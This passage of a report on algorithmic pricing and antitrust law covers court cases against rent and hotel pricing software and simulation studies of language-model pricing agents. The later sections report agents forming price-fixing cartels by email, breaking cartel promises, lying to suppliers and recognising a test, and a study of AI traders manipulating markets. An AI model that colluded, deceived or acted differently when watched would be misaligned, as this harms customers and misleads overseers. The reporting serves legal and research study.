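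Spread over 4.2 million flats and 85 months, the settlement fund comes to about $1 per flat per month before lawyers' fees, compared with Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25. A settlement's size also reflects the risk that renters would have lost at trial, so the lower figure does not mean the estimate is wrong.

Other state claims have continued separately, including a complaint the Kentucky Attorney General filed in state court in July 2025. No court has decided after a trial whether the landlords colluded.

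### Designed exchange or better forecast

One reason to think this was a designed exchange of information is that landlords gave RealPage confidential records and received recommendations that drew on their competitors' records. If the Justice Department's account is accurate, RealPage also built a firm floor and a flexible ceiling into the software and hosted meetings where landlords discussed pricing, neither of which a company selling only forecasts would have needed to do.

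The other view is that each landlord simply bought a better forecast. A program that predicts vacancies well is worth having even if no competitor uses it. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the Tennessee court saw several weaknesses in the conspiracy claim. Landlords had started using the software at different times, had not handed over all their pricing decisions and had no way to enforce the recommendations. The rent cuts in 2009 also suggest that the software did more than push rents up.

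RealPage could have an incentive to recommend either competitive or coordinated rents. Calder-Wang and Kim cite Joseph Harrington's argument that a software seller should recommend competitive prices, since higher ones might put customers off. They reply that coordinated rents become more profitable as more landlords join, which could help the seller keep its customers.

Both accounts can be partly true. The pooling of data was deliberate, and it probably improved forecasts. But forecasting alone does not easily explain why users' rents rose and their occupancy fell as more neighbours adopted the same program. The alleged firm floor and sharing of auto-accept settings are also hard to explain as forecasting, though no trial tested those allegations.

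RealPage's software passes the first test for an emergent outcome, because it appears to have worked as its owners intended. It also seems to pass the third. A landlord using the software while all other rents stayed fixed would still have had better forecasts, but could not have gained from coordination. However, the responses passed through a common supplier, so the programs were less independent than the bots that priced the fly book.

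The second test, whether anyone aimed at the joint result, depends on where the extra markup came from. If RealPage designed the software to maximise its users' combined profit, the higher rents were not emergent, even if some landlords thought they were buying only a forecast. Nor were they emergent if landlords chose the software because they expected their competitors to follow it. But if pooled data led the models to underestimate how readily tenants would leave, and everyone bought the software for ordinary reasons, the markup could be emergent.

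Inspecting the code could answer much of this question by showing which measure of demand the software used. The government now has the right to inspect it, and the monitor will report to the government once a year.

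## When the law finds an agreement between algorithms

The renters who sued RealPage had to allege an agreement as well as high rents, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, covers only contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. A seller that sets a high price on its own does not break it, and neither do ten sellers that each arrive at the same high price separately. *In re MultiPlan Health Insurance Provider Litigation* (Kennelly, 2025) quotes an earlier appeals court opinion, which said of competitors that the act "just forbids their agreeing or conspiring not to compete".

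This rule exists partly because a judge could do little about a high price that nobody agreed on. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road and both charge $4 a gallon. Each knows that the other would match a price cut within minutes, so neither cuts. A court could order them to ignore each other's prices, but no sensible business could obey. If it ordered them to charge less instead, it would have to keep setting the price of petrol. The law professor Donald Turner made much the same argument in 1962, and American courts have largely accepted it.

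### Evidence of an agreement

Competitors who fix prices rarely leave a written contract. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, listed phrases judges use for what plaintiffs must show, such as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme".

Most plaintiffs have only indirect evidence of an agreement. They start with *parallel conduct*, meaning that competitors behaved alike, for instance by all raising their prices in the same month. Parallel conduct alone is not enough, because competitors may be responding separately to the same costs. Plaintiffs also need *plus factors*, which are facts that suggest an agreement rather than independent choice. The Third Circuit names three kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same, and signs of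 a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances.

In a market with few sellers, wanting high prices and choosing not to undercut a rival are weak evidence of an agreement. The two petrol stations do both without having agreed on anything.

Plaintiffs must also show that the agreement was unreasonable, which courts judge by one of two standards. Under the *per se rule*, some agreements are illegal whatever their effects. Price-fixing among competitors is the standard example, and defendants cannot argue that the price was fair. *Duffy v. Yardi Systems, Inc.* (W.D. Wash. 2024) explains that under the *rule of reason*, the plaintiff must first prove substantial harm to competition in a particular market. The defendant can then point to a benefit, and the plaintiff can reply that a less harmful arrangement would have achieved it. A software company could cite better forecasts as a defence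 under the rule of reason, but not under the per se rule.

### A deal first, the code afterwards

The easiest cases involve people who agree on prices and then use software to carry out the agreement. David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's American marketplace, agreed with competing sellers on the prices of certain posters and wrote code that made his pricing software set those prices. In 2015 he pleaded guilty to price-fixing and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine. Prosecutors could have brought the same charge if he had typed in every price by hand.

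### Competitors with a common vendor

Landlords who buy the same software may never speak to one another. Each landlord's contract with the vendor is a *vertical* agreement, one between firms at different levels of a market, and such agreements are not illegal per se. Plaintiffs therefore usually allege a *hub-and-spoke conspiracy*, an agreement among competitors organised through a common supplier or adviser. The vendor is the hub and the competitors are the spokes. The hard part is proving the rim, the *horizontal* agreement among the competitors.

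In *Duffy v. Yardi*, renters sued Yardi, which sells rent-setting software, and ten owners or managers of flats. In December 2024 Judge Robert Lasnik refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they make an agreement plausible.

Lasnik identified two ways to establish an agreement. One comes from *Interstate Circuit*, a 1939 Supreme Court case in which a cinema operator asked several film distributors to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same request and that the plan would work only if all of them took part. The Court held that accepting such an invitation was enough for a conspiracy, even if the distributors had never discussed it among themselves. The renters argued that Yardi's advertising was a similar invitation because it promised landlords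 higher rents than a competitive market would allow.

The other way to show an agreement is through parallel conduct and plus factors. Lasnik quoted Judge Waverly Crenshaw, who handled the renters' cases against RealPage in Tennessee. Crenshaw had reasoned that giving private data to the vendor makes sense for a landlord only if it knows its competitors are doing the same. Sharing data on those terms is good evidence that the landlords agreed to pool it, but weaker evidence that they agreed on rents, because pooled data would also help a landlord who only wanted to predict vacancies.

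The two judges disagreed about the standard. Crenshaw chose the rule of reason, partly because economists had not studied this kind of software enough to presume it was harmful. Lasnik applied the per se rule, citing the Supreme Court's view that the machinery of a price-fixing scheme does not matter. Lasnik's reasoning is hard to fault if the landlords agreed to raise rents, but Crenshaw's caution makes more sense if they agreed only to share data.

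### The Atlantic City casino hotels

*Cornish-Adebiyi* concerns six casino hotels in Atlantic City and their software vendor, Cendyn. A trial judge dismissed the hotel guests' complaint because it lacked a "rim", meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves. The Third Circuit reversed on 29 July 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls the Third Circuit the first federal appeals court to let such a claim past a motion to dismiss.

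According to the complaint, Cendyn's Rainmaker program continuously collected each hotel's private prices and occupancy and used all the hotels' data to recommend rates to each one. The hotels allegedly accepted the recommendations 90% of the time. Staff needed special permission to override a recommendation, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it overrode them. The hotels argued that they kept the final say over prices. The Third Circuit replied that competitors who agree on a price have fixed it, even if they don't always charge it.

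The guests also alleged that room revenue rose by about 22% between 2017 and 2019 while occupancy fell by 8%. A casino hotel loses more money on an empty room than an ordinary hotel does, because it also loses what the guest would have gambled. The Third Circuit therefore expected at least some hotels to cut their rates, and wrote that it could think of no explanation other than collusion for why they did not.

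This seems too strong. The opinion's own footnotes show that the casinos' share of revenue fell from about 72% in 2017 to 55% in 2019, while the rooms' share rose from 11% to 19%. Hotels that depended more on room income would have less reason to sell rooms cheaply. Hard Rock, which opened in 2018 and allegedly used the same software, had no clear price trend, and its occupancy mostly rose.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations that put the same pricing formula into a spreadsheet would also be breaking the law. The Third Circuit answered that the hotels had allegedly done much more, pooling private data and relying on one another not to undercut. It borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. If a man named Bob may not collect every competitor's confidential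 pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either. The test works well for software that collects confidential plans and tells competitors what to charge, but its result is unclear for a vendor that uses only public prices.

The case has gone back to the trial court, where the guests will need evidence for what they have so far only alleged.

### Vendors that may not pool private data

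Evidence about the software can end a case before trial. In *Mach v. Yardi*, renters made similar claims under California law. In October 2025 a state judge granted Yardi summary judgment, a ruling made without a trial when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. According to Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*, the judge concluded that the software did not mix clients' private data. Covington's *California Court Rejects First Algorithmic Price-Fixing Case to Reach Summary Judgment* (2025) describes the case as the first on algorithmic pricing to get that far.

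Yardi then used the same source-code evidence in *Duffy*, according to a post on LexBlog, but with less success. Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit* reports that in 2026 the federal judge largely denied Yardi's request for summary judgment and let the renters seek evidence from the landlords. Source code can show what a program does with data, but not what landlords told one another or expected from their competitors. The court had already dismissed ten out-of-state defendants in March because it had no jurisdiction over them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yardi Antitrust Case Trimmed as Judge Nixes Out-of-State Parties* (2026).

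*Gibson v. Cendyn* involved Las Vegas hotels and the same vendor as the Atlantic City case. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims* (2025) explains that the guests claimed that the hotels had conspired with each other or, alternatively, that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn restrained trade. The trial judge rejected both claims, and the guests appealed only the one about the licences.

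In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled against the guests in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. The court required a causal link between the agreement and a restraint on competition, and found nothing in the terms or operation of the licences that restrained the sale of hotel rooms. Hotels that bought a licence could still ignore the recommendations. Skadden, the law firm that represented Caesars in Atlantic City, notes that the ruling is limited because the guests had not alleged that the recommendations relied on competitors' confidential information.

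The American Antitrust Institute asked a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the case (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, 2025). The ruling stood, and the Supreme Court declined to review it on 20 April 2026 (Perlman, *Justices Won't Review Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Pricing Suit*, 2026).

The Ninth and Third Circuit rulings could both be right, because the Ninth Circuit decided whether separate licences restrained trade, while the Third Circuit decided whether hotels had plausibly agreed with one another. The conflict is therefore narrower than it appears in A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed*, which says that the two courts reached opposite conclusions, and in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* by Goerlich, Powell and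 colleagues (2026), which suggests that the Supreme Court might step in.

### MultiPlan and alignment without pooled data

The litigation against MultiPlan shows that plaintiffs can allege a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves, even if the algorithm uses only public data. MultiPlan works for health insurers and other payers of medical bills. When a patient sees a doctor who has no contract with the insurer, MultiPlan's Data iSight program calculates a payment, and MultiPlan can negotiate with the doctor. Doctors and hospitals allege that the payers agreed to keep these payments low. Antitrust law treats such an agreement among buyers much like an agreement among sellers to keep prices high.

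Judge Matthew Kennelly let the antitrust claims proceed in June 2025. He was not persuaded that Data iSight pooled private data, because MultiPlan's documents described its sources as public. But the complaints also alleged that MultiPlan's staff passed information between payers. In one email, an executive offered to bring the insurer United "back into alignment with its primary competitor group". MultiPlan's documents also listed the settings that payers typically chose, such as capping payments for hospital inpatients at 250% of the rate under Medicare, the federal health insurance program.

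Kennelly compared this with *Masonite*, a 1942 Supreme Court case. A maker of hardboard signed separate contracts that let it set its distributors' minimum prices, and each distributor learned that the others had signed too. In Kennelly's reading, that knowledge turned the separate contracts into a horizontal agreement, though he acknowledged that another appeals court reads the case differently.

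HFMA's *MultiPlan antitrust litigation gains momentum after rulings for providers* reported in July 2026 that 36 test cases were moving towards trials in early 2028, and that some plaintiffs could add 17 insurers as defendants. MultiPlan, now called Claritev, denies any conspiracy and says its rates are only recommendations.

Insurers can cite a ruling less favourable to doctors in *Long Island Anesthesiologists*, a case against United that failed on appeal in February 2026. The *Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), filed in a similar lawsuit, notes that the Second Circuit called hiring a vendor to offer lower rates a "run-of-the-mill business practice". That reasoning supports any insurer accused only of hiring a vendor, but it does not answer an allegation that hundreds of payers knowingly used the same vendor to align their rates.

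### Eturas and the duty to object

European Union law also covers *concerted practices*, in which competitors knowingly coordinate without a full agreement. The EU Court of Justice applied this concept to software in its 2016 *Eturas* ruling. The operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system had messaged travel agencies through the system to announce a 3% cap on online discounts, and then programmed the cap into the software. Agencies could still offer bigger discounts, but this took extra steps.

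The court held that national judges may presume that an agency took part if it knew about the message and did nothing. The agency could rebut the presumption by publicly objecting, reporting the message to the authorities, or presenting other evidence, such as that it regularly gave larger discounts. Sending the message did not by itself prove that every agency had read it.

An American court might reach the same result through *Interstate Circuit*, but the European ruling makes it clearer that a firm can become liable by staying silent. If a vendor announced to all its clients that its software would now prevent undercutting, a client in Europe that ignored the message would risk liability. Both approaches still require a message or plan that the competitors knew about.

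### New laws in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. The data can be public, so Amazon's repricing tool would seem to qualify. But using or distributing such an algorithm is illegal only as part of a conspiracy, or if the user or distributor coerces someone else into adopting its recommendation.

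An earlier draft of the law would have banned algorithms that rely on competitors' private data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025). Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025) suggests that without this ban, the law may prohibit little that was not already illegal. The coercion rule could matter more, because it applies even without an agreement among competitors. The law does not define coercion, so courts will have to decide whether making a recommendation tedious to reject counts.

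The law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint must make an agreement plausible but need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Morgan Lewis says federal courts generally expect such facts, although Lasnik read the federal standard as no stricter than California's new one. A companion law raises the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million and adds civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025). Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that firms that build and use their own pricing programs are unaffected.

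New York's law is stricter but applies only to housing. It took effect on 15 December 2025. Multifamily Dive describes it as the first statewide ban on setting rents with pricing algorithms. According to Newsday, the banned software includes programs that recommend rents, renewal terms or ideal occupancy levels.

RealPage sued before the ban took effect and asked a federal court to block it. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the company argues mainly that a recommended rent is speech protected by the First Amendment. New York's attorney general replied that the lawsuit would weaken antitrust enforcement and loosen long-standing limits on commercial speech, as May (2026) reports in *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says*.

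By the end of September 2026 a federal judge had granted RealPage a preliminary injunction against New York's rent software law, finding the company only "marginally" likely to win on free speech, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The state asked the judge to reconsider (Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*). RealPage opposed the request. The order blocks only part of the law (Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

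Members of a cartel also communicate in words, and the First Amendment does not protect their agreement. It is harder to justify a ban on advice to a landlord who has made no agreement with anyone. California's law is less open to this objection because it requires a conspiracy or coercion, but that requirement also means the law does not cover high prices that programs reach independently.

### The gap for independent learners

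All the American cases above involve either an explicit deal or a common vendor. Two sellers whose separate programs learn to keep prices high, like those in the Calvano experiment, have neither. The argument that they would escape liability has three premises:

1. Liability for high prices requires an agreement.
2. An agreement requires a meeting of minds.
3. Programs that learn independently involve no meeting of minds, either between the programs or between their owners.

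If all three are true, the sellers' high prices are lawful.

The first premise is true of Section 1 but not of all American competition law. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against "unfair methods of competition", and its case over Amazon's Project Nessie does not depend on any agreement with the rivals that followed Amazon's prices. But an appeals court limited this power in 1984, in a case against makers of petrol additives over practices that each had adopted separately. The court required either an agreement or some oppressive or anticompetitive purpose, so a seller that merely installed a learning program would have a good defence.

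Scholars have attacked the second premise for decades. In 1969 Richard Posner argued that tacit collusion is a kind of agreement, because a seller that raises its price makes an offer that rivals accept by following. The law professor Louis Kaplow has argued more recently that there is no good economic reason to treat spoken and unspoken coordination differently, since both raise prices in the same way. Kaplow's argument is persuasive about the harm to buyers, but it does not solve Turner's problem of what a court should order the sellers to do. As a judge in 2015, Posner ruled for phone companies accused of fixing the price of text messages, accepting that tacit collusion was lawful.

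The third premise is strong for the programs, since a Q-learner's table of estimated profits contains no promise, but it is weaker for the owners. If two sellers told each other they would install the same program to avoid a price war, they would have an agreement before the program set any prices. But if each chose the program independently, even hoping its rival would do the same, current law would probably treat their choices as parallel conduct.

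### Harrington's proposal and the judge's problem

Joseph Harrington, the economist whose definition of collusion Calvano and colleagues use, proposed in 2018 to make certain pricing algorithms illegal in themselves. A seller would be liable for using a program that rewards rivals for keeping prices high and punishes them for undercutting, even without ever communicating with those rivals. Courts look for communication partly because they cannot read a manager's mind, but they can examine a program's code or test how it reacts to different prices. Harrington suggested using simulated markets to identify features found in colluding programs but not in competing ones, then testing the effect of banning them.

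Profitable pricing can look like punishment. Suppose both of Calvano's sellers charge 1.78 and one cuts its price to 1.60. If the other expects that price to last, its most profitable price in the next round is about 1.53. The programs in the experiment charged about 1.54, so a judge who saw only this response could not tell punishment from ordinary competition.

A smaller price cut would be more revealing. If the first seller dropped only to 1.74, the most profitable reply would be about 1.59, and a reply of 1.54 would be lower than immediate profit could explain. The judge could also ask why the second seller had not already undercut the first, since that would have been profitable as long as the first stayed at 1.78. A simulation can answer these questions clearly, but in a real case each side would bring its own estimate of demand, and a small error could make independent pricing look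 like collusion.

Harrington's rule would also miss programs that raise prices without punishing anyone. It would not cover Brown and MacKay's fast bot, the seller that picks prices at random, or Hansen's sellers, whose programs ignore each other. MacKay and Weinstein therefore favour regulating pricing algorithms directly, because a single seller's program can raise prices without collusion.

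## Language-model agents that set prices and trade

Harrington's proposal depends on a court being able to read or test a pricing program, but a language model's code contains no pricing rule to read. A pricing agent's prices depend on the model, its instructions and the market information available to it.

Firms have started to use language-model agents to set prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) mentions that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by letting them run businesses, had agents choose the stock, suppliers and prices for seven real vending machines, according to its *Safety Report August 2025*. But Keppo and colleagues note that these deployments are too recent to have produced public data at scale. Nobody has publicly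 traced a real price rise or market crash to language-model agents, and the evidence on how they compete comes from simulations.

### What a pricing agent reads and writes

A language model keeps no memory between one request and the next, so the software around it has to supply everything it needs each time. In the set-up designed by Fish and colleagues, which most later studies copy, the agent receives a text with four parts in every round:

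1. Its goal, in ordinary words.
2. The marginal cost, and a ceiling that discourages absurd prices.
3. A record of the last 100 rounds, with both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit.
4. The "plans and insights" it wrote in the previous round.

The agent then explains its reasoning, writes new notes and sets a price. It does not receive the demand formula or any indication that its rival is also a program.

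The notes let a strategy carry over from one round to the next. Lee, who uses a shorter version with 20 rounds of history, gives a sample plan to hold at 2.10 and match any rival that drops below 2.00. A language model can write down a threat like that in round two, without the long training a Q-learner needs.

### Two wordings of the same instruction

Fish and colleagues placed pairs of GPT-4 agents in Calvano's market, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. All the agents were told to prioritise maximising the user's long-run profit. One version of the prompt added that the agent should "not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version in 21 markets for 300 rounds.

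Prices ended above the competitive level with both wordings. They were much higher with the profit wording, in some markets above the monopoly price, and combined profits came close to the monopoly level. At one round every 15 minutes, 300 rounds take about three days, while Calvano's Q-learners would have taken 24 years on average.

The sentence about undercutting gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the profit wording whether pricing below a competitor usually sells more, they consistently answered yes. The wording changed how much weight the agents gave this point. A manager could easily write either sentence without thinking about competition.

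Fish and colleagues collected this data from GPT-4, now an old model, in December 2023 and January 2024. The August 2026 version of their paper finds the same pattern with GPT-5.2, which is far more capable, though no longer OpenAI's newest model. Other models respond less strongly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* repeated the test with DeepSeek-V3.1, and the profit wording again led to higher prices. But only about 5% of those markets ended above the monopoly price, and about a quarter did not exceed the competitive price. With the undercutting wording, the average price was below the competitive level.

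Fish and colleagues searched the agents' notes to find out why the agents keep prices high. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mention a price war, and 221 of these are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers rewound the markets to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent set its price again. The agent then charged substantially more.

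The notes therefore affect the price. They are weaker evidence of why prices are normally high, because fewer than 0.3% of the sentences mention price wars, and the implanted sentences all advised against cutting prices sharply or constantly. An agent that doesn't cut its price after reading that advice has followed an instruction, regardless of the reason given for it.

The agents also lowered their prices after a rival did, and the effect faded over several rounds. Fish and colleagues interpret this as punishment, but ordinary competition could explain part of it, since the most profitable response to a 10-cent cut in this market is a cut of roughly 4 cents. Forcing one agent to cut its price, as in the Calvano experiment, would be a better test.

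### Full records and summaries

Bichler and colleagues studied a market where high prices are harder to sustain, because the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents built on the Fish design still kept prices high.

By contrast, two agents of a second kind drove prices down close to the competitive level. Each made a decision only every 25 or 50 rounds, when it read a summary of how its own past prices had performed and set how often to charge each price on a list. Ordinary software then drew the actual prices according to those frequencies. This kind of agent is much cheaper to run, which matters for a shop selling low-value goods.

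The two designs differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues varied one feature at a time in the Calvano market. Asking for a list of probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the round-by-round record with a summary each lowered prices a lot. They ran each variant only five times and the results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

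An agent that sees only its own sales can't tell a rival's price cut from a slow week, so it doesn't know when to punish the rival. The agents' notes fit this explanation. Agents discussed the rival in 96–99% of their notes when they saw full records and the rival's prices, but in only 3–6% when they saw summaries and the rival's prices were hidden.

Bichler and colleagues found that a simple search rule reproduces most of what the second design does. It gives each price a score:

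*score = recent profit at this price − penalty × steps above the price charged most often lately*

The rule favours prices with high scores but adapts slowly. Lower prices carry no such penalty, so the search tends to move towards them when two of these agents compete.

A firm would not necessarily choose the design that keeps prices high. Over 2,000 rounds, the summary-reading agent earned 71–72% of combined profits against each of four standard learning algorithms, mainly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. The Fish-style agent did well in a single run against one such learner, but a program that tracked its price and stayed one or two steps below it took 71% of the profits. The agent abandoned its high price after about 200 rounds against that program.

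A naive rival is easier to lead to higher prices. One rule in the study raised its price by a step after each round in which it sold something and lowered it by a step otherwise. From the third round, the Fish-style agent matched the rule's price. Tied sellers split the customers, so the rule kept making sales and raising its price, and the agent kept following. Both reached the highest allowed price in round 21 and stayed there. This was only one run, but prices rose without any threat or a second language model.

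### Sellers with different goals and data

Competing firms are unlikely to give their agents identical goals and data. Keppo and colleagues varied both, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1, a model anyone can download. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by prompting it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
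| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The result for unequal patience matches the theory of tacit collusion, and the result for unequal data agrees with that of Bichler and colleagues. A difference in model size had little effect, except that the models took much longer to settle. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed.

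Oddly, three sellers raised prices further than two, but they took longer to do so. The low figure for five sellers means only that they had not coordinated by the end of the experiment.

Lee's results suggest that buyers have little protection from high prices even in a market with four sellers. Lee put four agents in a version of Calvano's market, each running the cheapest current model from its provider, with reasoning set as low as possible. Markets of four Claude agents reached a profit gain of 79%, and Gemini markets reached 72%. For comparison, prices 11% above the competitive level, as in the table, would give a profit gain of only about 29% in Lee's market. DeepSeek markets reached 24%. GPT agents gained nothing because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

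Lee then mixed the models, in two-by-two combinations and in a market with one of each. On average, the mixed markets were no less collusive than the single-model ones. Adding Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, raised profits, while adding Claude lowered them because it opened with lower prices and followed its rivals' cuts. Prices never settled when two of the four agents were GPT.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between agents make collusion fragile, while Lee finds that mixing models does not by itself reduce it. These findings are compatible. Lee's agents came from different companies but had the same goal and information. In the study by Keppo and colleagues, the pairs that colluded less differed in those two respects, and the pair that differed only in model size kept prices high. If this pattern holds, two shops using models from rival vendors may still charge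 high prices, provided both prompts ask for long-run profit and both agents can see the other's price.

In Lee's mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT, so the agents that raised prices were not the ones that profited most from the increases. Under the demand formula, if one seller charges 2.05 and the other three charge 2.00, the higher-priced seller earns 0.178 a round and each of the others earns 0.208, about 16% more. The Gemini agents accepted earning less. Once a market had settled, they responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only about one time in five.

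That is a weak threat. A seller that dropped to 1.50 while the others stayed at the monopoly price would earn 0.34 instead of 0.20, yet the followers mostly stayed a few cents below the leader. They may have predicted a price war, or they may never have tried a deep cut. If they never tried one, the high prices are closer to what Calvano and colleagues call spurious collusion. All four models are small and cheap, so the ranking may not hold for the same companies' best models.

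### Vending machines that exchange emails

In all of these experiments, the agents could communicate only through prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by Andon Labs, they can also communicate by email. Several models each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version, in which the score is the bank balance at the end.

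In February 2026, Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena and that bottled water had risen to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate collusion in its Arena games. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but the share devoted to coordination was also more than twice as high.

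The agreements did not always last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes games between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which wrote to one another under pseudonyms. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance at the other two sellers' customers. Sellers can break a promise without penalty when nobody can enforce it, which is why economists put more weight on the threat of retaliation than on talk.

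In another simulation, described in the forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds with a messaging channel. With every model tested, the agents used the channel to agree on price floors and enforce them.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on 24 September, reports that none of these three models, the newest in the Arena, colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas its predecessor, Opus 5, had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, with an average balance of $10,530 against about $8,000 for each of the others. All three models lied to suppliers, so they were not honest in general.

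Four games is a small sample, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In November, Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had identified the single-player version as a test and recalled details from the paper describing it, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. A model that thinks it is playing a game might fix prices because the customers aren't real, or refuse to because someone is watching. A low rate of collusion in the Arena is therefore only modest evidence of how the same model would run a real shop.

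Cartels of this kind are also hard to classify under the three tests for an emergent outcome. The agents were told to make money, and they did so in a way that no owner had asked for and that would be illegal for people. No designer aimed at high prices, but the agents proposed them in emails, so the joint result appeared in writing before it happened. In the fly book case, by contrast, neither program contained the $23.7 million price.

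### Speculators that hold back

Traders can also gain by competing less, but they do this by buying or selling less rather than by charging more. Suppose two funds know that a share now trading at $10 is worth $11. Every 1,000 shares they buy together push the price up by 10 cents, and they pay the final price for every share.

| Fund A buys | Fund B buys | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
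|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,333 | 3,333 | $10.67 | $1,111 | $1,111 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | $10.50 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| 3,750 | 2,500 | $10.63 | $1,406 | $938 |

In the first row, neither fund can gain by changing its order alone. Both earn more if each buys only 2,500 shares, but then either could earn still more by buying 3,750. If the situation repeats, each fund's threat of heavy trading can keep the other at 2,500. This requires a discount factor of about 0.53, the same as in Pindyck's market.

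Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, worked out when informed speculators could collude in theory, then simulated markets in which Q-learning programs, not language models, did the trading. Without any agreement or communication, the programs learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing. In some markets, this happened because they learned to punish a rival that traded too heavily. In others, it happened because they shared a learning error, abandoning aggressive trades after a few unlucky results. Calvano's critics suspect pricing programs of a similar error.

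The people on the other side of these trades lose money. The price also reflects less of what the funds know about the share's real value, because in the example it stops at $10.50 instead of $10.67. Anyone who relies on the price, such as a company deciding whether to issue new shares, therefore has worse information.

### Speculators that plan ahead

Later work by Dou and Goldstein, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes nearly the opposite behavior. It concerns AI systems that choose an action partly for how it will change the market later. Its model includes trend-followers, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, and arbitrageurs with too little money to correct every mispricing. A few well-informed speculators buy heavily at the same time, the trend-followers push the rising price higher, and the speculators then sell to them together. The same scheme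 works in reverse, producing a fall instead of a bubble. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes this as manipulation of the trend-followers.

A trader that considered only the next trade would not buy a share it knew to be overpriced. The scheme requires the speculators to plan ahead and time their sales together, since one that sold early would end the rise for the others. The result shows what capable planners could gain in a market with enough trend-followers, but not that any existing trading agent behaves this way.

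Such a crash would differ from the flash crash of 2010 because the speculators make their money from the swing in prices, even if their owners asked only for profit. Nobody is known to have aimed at a crash in 2010, and Navinder Sarao's fake orders were meant to profit from small price movements.

### Wealth managers with the same safety rule

Trading programs can cause a crash without clever planning if enough of them sell for the same reason on the same day. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulated a market where AI agents manage the savings of many individual clients. Each agent forms a view of 20 shares, proposes a portfolio, runs an automatic risk check and trades. Kohli represented the agents with equations, not actual language models, and took the movements of the underlying shares from 33 years of American data.

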